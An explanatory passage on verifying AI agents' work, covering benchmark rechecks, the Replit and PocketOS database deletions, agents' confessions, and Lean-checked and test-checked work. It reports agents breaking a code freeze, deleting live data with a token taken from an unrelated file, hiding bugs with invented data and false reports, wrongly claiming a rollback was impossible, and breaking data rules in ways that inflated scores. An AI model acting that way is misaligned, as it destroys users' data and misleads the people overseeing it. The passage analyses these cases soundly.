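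Checks are sometimes wrong too. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and one in ten wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. If the agent is right 70% of the time, 96% of the accepted answers are right (0.7 out of 0.7 + 0.03). If the agent is right only 10% of the time, the share falls to 53% (0.1 out of 0.1 + 0.09). Extra attempts don't improve either figure, because they also produce more wrong answers that the check could accept.

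Sediqin and colleagues found many such mistakes in ordinary tests of agents. When they reran the graders of Agents' Last Exam on the saved work, two to nine recorded passes per model became failures. They then checked for answers with no real calculation behind them, false claims of success and results that changed between runs. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes by five models survived all the checks. On Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes did, and inconsistency was the main reason for rejecting the rest. These standards are strict, since a user who needs the work only once may not care whether the agent could repeat it.

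In ten of the 312 runs in the flight experiment, the agent broke the rules about data, for example by training its program on flights meant only for testing. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so keeping the best result would favour runs that broke the rules. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected these runs first and then kept the best of three attempts, the typical score was 0.0081 higher than for a single attempt, almost as much as the 0.0091 they gained by switching to the larger model. However, the programs kept only about a third of their improvement over the original on flights from the following year, so testing on one year's data is an imperfect check on whether a program will work in the next.

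Checking is even more useful inside a long task. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If a perfect check follows every step, and the agent can retry a failed step once with an independent attempt, a step goes wrong only one time in 10,000. The agent then completes 99% of its tasks, although its model is no better at predicting text. Retrying works only for steps that the agent can undo. A software test can catch a bad line of code before anyone uses it, but a check that runs after an email has gone out can only detect the mistake.

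## Agents in real use: accidents, the explanations agents gave, and work that held up

Without being asked, programming agents deleted the live databases of two small companies, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Each owner then asked the agent what had happened and published its answers, so readers can compare what the agents did with how they explained it.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service whose agent writes software from descriptions in plain English. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, spent about 100 hours over nine days building an app with it. He loved Replit at first. On the eighth day he complained that the agent was using invented data and false reports to hide bugs, and on the ninth he found that it had deleted the database.

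Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Lemkin also said he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do something, but it isn't clear what. SaaStr's account connects these warnings with the freeze, whereas The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes the remark just after describing a database of 4,000 invented people.

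The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context. SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, and the agent broke it again on July 20, seconds after Lemkin posted a complaint about the lack of enforcement. The agent could also change the live data directly, because Replit used the same database for development and for the finished app, which SaaStr hadn't realised. According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from some database queries and then ran commands that erased the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

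The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved version, was impossible in this case. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit had already stated in its quick-start guide that rollbacks include database changes, as The Stack pointed out. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent hadn't had access to the proper internal documentation, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

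When Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it said, among other reasons, that it had "panicked instead of thinking". At his request, it also rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100.

Masad announced separate databases for development and live data, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's 2026 documentation confirms that the agent's sessions use the development database and the published app uses a separate one. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze once the agent is allowed to write code again.

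### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane describes what happened when the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the company's system.

The agent came across a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's software. It found an access token (a password for programs) in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the volume, which contained the live database, with a single request to Railway. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

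The agent had been running under rules from both Cursor and PocketOS. In its later answer, it quoted a rule against destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asks for them. It also quoted a rule never to guess, written in capitals with a swearword. Crane says the quoted rules match Cursor's documented instructions and the project's own.

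Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and didn't know it could also delete live data. He blames Railway for not letting customers restrict what a token can do. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project. But he concedes that Railway's website didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account.

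Railway did not ask for confirmation. It kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind, but it carried out deletion requests from programs immediately.

The recent backups seemed to have gone too, because Railway stored them with the volume. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping car rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as it confirmed to Live Science for *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps backups elsewhere for disasters, and that the old deletion route had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. The widely repeated story that the agent destroyed the database and all its backups is therefore only partly right.

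By May 1, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot itself. The request to delete the volume is well established because Railway published the same command from its side, but the agent's reason for sending it is much less certain.

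### What the confessions are worth

Both agents admitted a great deal. Their admissions mix several kinds of statement, which need different evidence:

| What the agent said | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| The user never asked for a deletion (PocketOS) | The conversation |
| It hadn't read Railway's documentation first (PocketOS) | The log of the agent's actions |
| It had broken a rule about destructive commands (PocketOS) | The wording of the rule |
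| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging (PocketOS) | Reasoning text from before the deletion, if it mentions this guess |
| It had panicked (Replit) | Nothing in an ordinary log |

The first two are easy to get right. When the user asks for an explanation, the context already contains the rules, the commands and their results, and the model writes its answer from these. The question may also supply much of the answer. Lemkin's question, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, already mentioned the deletion, the freeze and the lack of permission. Anyone with the same record could have written most of the confession, so it matters very little that the agent wrote it.

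The third is less accurate than it looks. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, but the rule it quoted was about git commands, and a request to Railway isn't a git command. Deleting the volume clearly went against the rule's purpose, but the agent could have defended itself by pointing out the gap in the wording. It apologized without mentioning the gap. Live Science mentions earlier studies in which agents tried to please the user, and a user who has just lost a database would presumably be more pleased by a full admission of guilt than by an argument about the rule's wording.

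Only the last two statements are about causes. The guess about staging matters most in practice. A clear "production" label might have prevented the accident if the agent really took the volume for test data, but it might not have helped if the agent never considered which data the volume held. The log of commands and the apology could be identical in both cases.

"Panicked" is what a human engineer might well write after such a mistake. It is therefore likely text whatever happened in the network.

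In principle, a model has slightly more information than a human reader does. It processes the earlier text again when it answers, and Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" showed that Claude can sometimes use its earlier internal activity as well as the words. But that experiment was about whether Claude had meant to say a single word, which is much less than explaining a decision made many steps earlier. If the harness has since condensed the history, the model may have less information than someone who reads the full log.

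A forum post, *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, shows how easy it is to explain an agent's behaviour afterwards. If an agent ignores the limits of its authorisation, we can say that finishing the task mattered more to it, and if it stops, we can say that it understood the limits and decided to respect them. Both explanations sound plausible, but neither would have predicted what the agent did. This is true whether the explanation comes from the agent or its owner.

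The false claim about rollbacks concerned Replit's software rather than the model's reasons. It was potentially more harmful than the apology, since it could have persuaded Lemkin to give up on the data. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the claim if he had known what he had since learned. *Why You Can’t Trust a Chatbot to Talk About Itself* uses this case to argue that a model generally can't inspect the system it runs in, so it answers questions about its abilities with educated guesses based on what people wrote about earlier models.

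The article also discusses Grok, a chatbot that gave several conflicting reasons for its own temporary suspension, and concludes that asking it for its reasons yields no useful answers. As a general rule, this goes a little too far. The PocketOS agent's answer pointed to the relevant rules and to the documentation it hadn't read, which are useful things to look into, but the answer is a poor basis for deciding who was at fault. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone who had just seen a chatbot contribute to a major mistake could expect it to assign blame accurately.

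After a much smaller accident in November 2026, the agent gave a more modest explanation. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an agent that did the grocery shopping for Matt Smith, who works at an investment firm, ordered four cartons of 18 eggs. When Smith asked why, the agent said it had no good explanation and could find no note about choosing four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photo of the shopping list. Smith replied that the list had no such line, and the agent concluded that it had added the eggs without any reason.

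The first answer was the best because it accurately described the record. The second was a plausible guess that Smith happened to be able to refute. The third also went beyond the evidence, since the lack of a note doesn't show that there was no cause. Something in the context may have made eggs likely, or the system may have sampled an unlikely token and continued from there.

### Finding the cause by running the agent again

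A more reliable way to test an explanation is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this automatically. It samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. For example, the model Gemma made a programming error that seemed to come from misleading parameter names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

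The system also writes an explanation of each case. Karvonen and colleagues often find these explanations compelling, but they treat only the measured results as facts, because many of the explanations probably leave out something important or are partly wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether looking inside the network could replace the experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to predict whether a given edit would change another model's behaviour. It did no better with tools that read the other model's activity than with the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but their output almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Probes have a similar limitation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of their cases were simple, and that the tools may be more useful for behaviour such as deliberately fooling a grader.

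Someone could test the PocketOS agent's explanation in the same way, by copying the project with fake data, restarting the agent 30 times from just before the deletion, and then repeating this with the volume clearly labelled as production data. If the agent deleted the volume 12 times without the label and once with it, its claim about guessing would be quite plausible. If it deleted the volume 12 times in both cases, it would be very unlikely that the cause was mistaking the volume for test data. Neither Crane nor SaaStr reports an experiment like this, so the causes of both deletions remain unknown.

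### The model's share and the system's share

The fact that agents work by predicting text can't explain why this one deleted a volume, because an agent that finds a credential mismatch and asks the user for help is also predicting the next token. Some commentators still explain the accidents this way. Abdelwahab writes that a "next word predictor machine" will do what such machines do, and Torsten Volk, an analyst whom TechTarget quotes on the Replit case, says that the model just predicts what sounds right.

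The models did make serious mistakes. The Replit agent acted against a plain instruction. The PocketOS agent chose a drastic fix for a small problem, used a token from an unrelated file, and didn't check what it was about to delete. In both cases a careful engineer would have stopped and asked.

These mistakes caused serious damage because the surrounding systems allowed it. If Replit had already separated its databases, the same commands would have erased test data. If Crane's token had worked only for staging, Railway would have refused the request. Each accident required both a bad decision by the model and a system that carried it out, so asking which changes would have prevented the damage, and how dependable each one is, is more useful than dividing the blame by percentage.

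An instruction in the context makes some actions less probable but doesn't block any of them. Crane likewise calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". But a server that checks a token's permissions will refuse a forbidden request no matter how the agent has interpreted its instructions.

Crane wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name. That would stop a person from clicking the wrong button, but an agent can type a name as easily as it can send a request. His other suggestions, such as approval by text message, are better because they require a person to approve the operation. Even then, someone who has to approve 50 harmless actions a day may approve a destructive one without reading it.

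Being able to undo an action helps even when the agent and the person approving it are both wrong. Abdelwahab says the 48-hour delay means this problem can't happen again. That is true of deleted volumes, as long as someone notices within two days. Crane noticed almost at once. The delay wouldn't have helped SaaStr, because its agent ran commands inside the database without deleting the storage. Protecting against that kind of damage requires a separate test database or a way to restore an earlier version.

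Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something in one session out of 10,000. A company that runs 200 sessions a day would have about seven such deletions a year. A model that made half as many mistakes would still cause three or four. Restricting the agent to test data wouldn't reduce the number of mistakes, but the company would lose perhaps an hour of work each time instead of its customer records. The restriction would also prevent the agent from repairing the live system, which is the job some companies most want to hand over.

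*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes some incidents in 2026 in which agents kept pursuing a goal by means no human colleague would have considered reasonable. The phrase "likely text" alone is a poor description of such behaviour.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. Because the zeta function encodes the prime numbers, this gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

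Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Alpöge released this claimed proof without a paper, only as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so nobody could have judged the proof quickly by reading it.

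A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared the proof correct. (Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The communities had checked four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained this statement, and experts in number theory and in Lean had examined it carefully.
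2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matches the theorem in Alpöge's code.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that accepts or rejects proofs, accepted this one. So did several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, so a bug in the kernel is very unlikely to have let a false step through.

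The third check is easy to overlook, but the kernel alone would accept a valid proof of something trivial under the name "Riemann hypothesis". According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published the four criteria eight days before the release, so they weren't made up to suit this proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately compiled all 175,187 files and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems and found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the checking programs, not Claude, determined whether the proof passed. Rubinstein published the scripts so that anyone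 can rerun them. A shortened, 76,000-line version of the proof passed the checks later that month.

The checks didn't depend on Claude's confidence in its proof, on its explanation of how it had found the proof, or on anyone understanding it. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The second draft had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright. The checks therefore let mathematicians be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true while they are still working out why, without having to understand how Claude works internally.

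The day Alpöge released the proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand in the traditional way. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. So careful reading is also an outside check, but in a proof that long it is much better at finding errors than at ruling them out.

Torres summarises a report that Alpöge guided Claude over months of repeated attempts, and at least one attempt at Anthropic failed. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude hadn't been able to resolve the hypothesis but had found a smaller result while trying, which it then helped turn into a Lean proof. When Lean rejects a step, the mathematician loses some time and can try again, whereas the PocketOS agent's one bad request immediately affected real customers.

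### Porting Bun

Most work can't be checked as strictly as Lean checks a proof, but software can come fairly close. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days.

A translated program is unusually easy to check because the old program shows what the new one should do. The same tests can run on both, and any difference suggests a mistake. Rust's compiler also won't build a program with certain common memory errors, except in sections marked as unsafe. A model can therefore make many mistakes at first and still produce working software, because the tests and the compiler keep catching them.

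Passing tests is weaker evidence than a proof that Lean has verified as correct. Tests cover only the situations someone thought of, so a program that passes 10,000 of them may fail on the next input. But passing tests is still much better evidence than the agent's own message that the job is done. Replit's agent produced false reports about a test, and Lemkin could discover that they were false only by checking for himself.

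### Why these cases don't give a failure rate

The Replit case shows that an agent can break an instruction written in capital letters, and the Riemann proof shows that a language model can help settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Because each is a single case, neither shows how often such things happen.

Crane lists several earlier accidents with Cursor and sees a clear pattern in them. In one, an agent acknowledged an order not to run anything and then ran more commands. The accidents may well share a cause, but we can't work out an accident rate from a list of failures without knowing how many sessions went well. Suppose one agent has had 50 published accidents in 100 million sessions and another has had five in a million. The first agent looks ten times worse in the news, although its accident rate is a tenth of the other's.

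Accidents are also more likely to be published when they make a good story. A deleted database makes a better story than a wrongly renamed file, especially if the agent wrote a confession. Lemkin and Crane both posted their experiences on social media, but many companies would rather keep quiet about losing their customers' data. The published cases could therefore be a tiny share of all accidents or a large share of the serious ones.

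Successes are also reported selectively. People write about a rewrite that took 11 days, but rarely about one they gave up after three weeks. The Riemann hypothesis is famous partly because it was so hard to prove, so the case is weak evidence of how Claude would do on an ordinary problem, and no evidence of how it would do on problems whose answers no computer can check.

A study that counts every case avoids much of this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes, which colleagues usually review) doubled per developer, and the share that the firm later reverted didn't rise.

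That is encouraging, because the figure includes routine cases that nobody would write a post about. But if the share of changes reverted stays the same while output doubles, the number reverted doubles too. At a rate of 3%, for example, a team that goes from 1,000 changes to 2,000 would revert 60 instead of 30. A firm also reverts only the changes that someone has found to be bad. If reviewers can't keep up, as the title suggests, more mistakes could stay in the code without affecting this figure.
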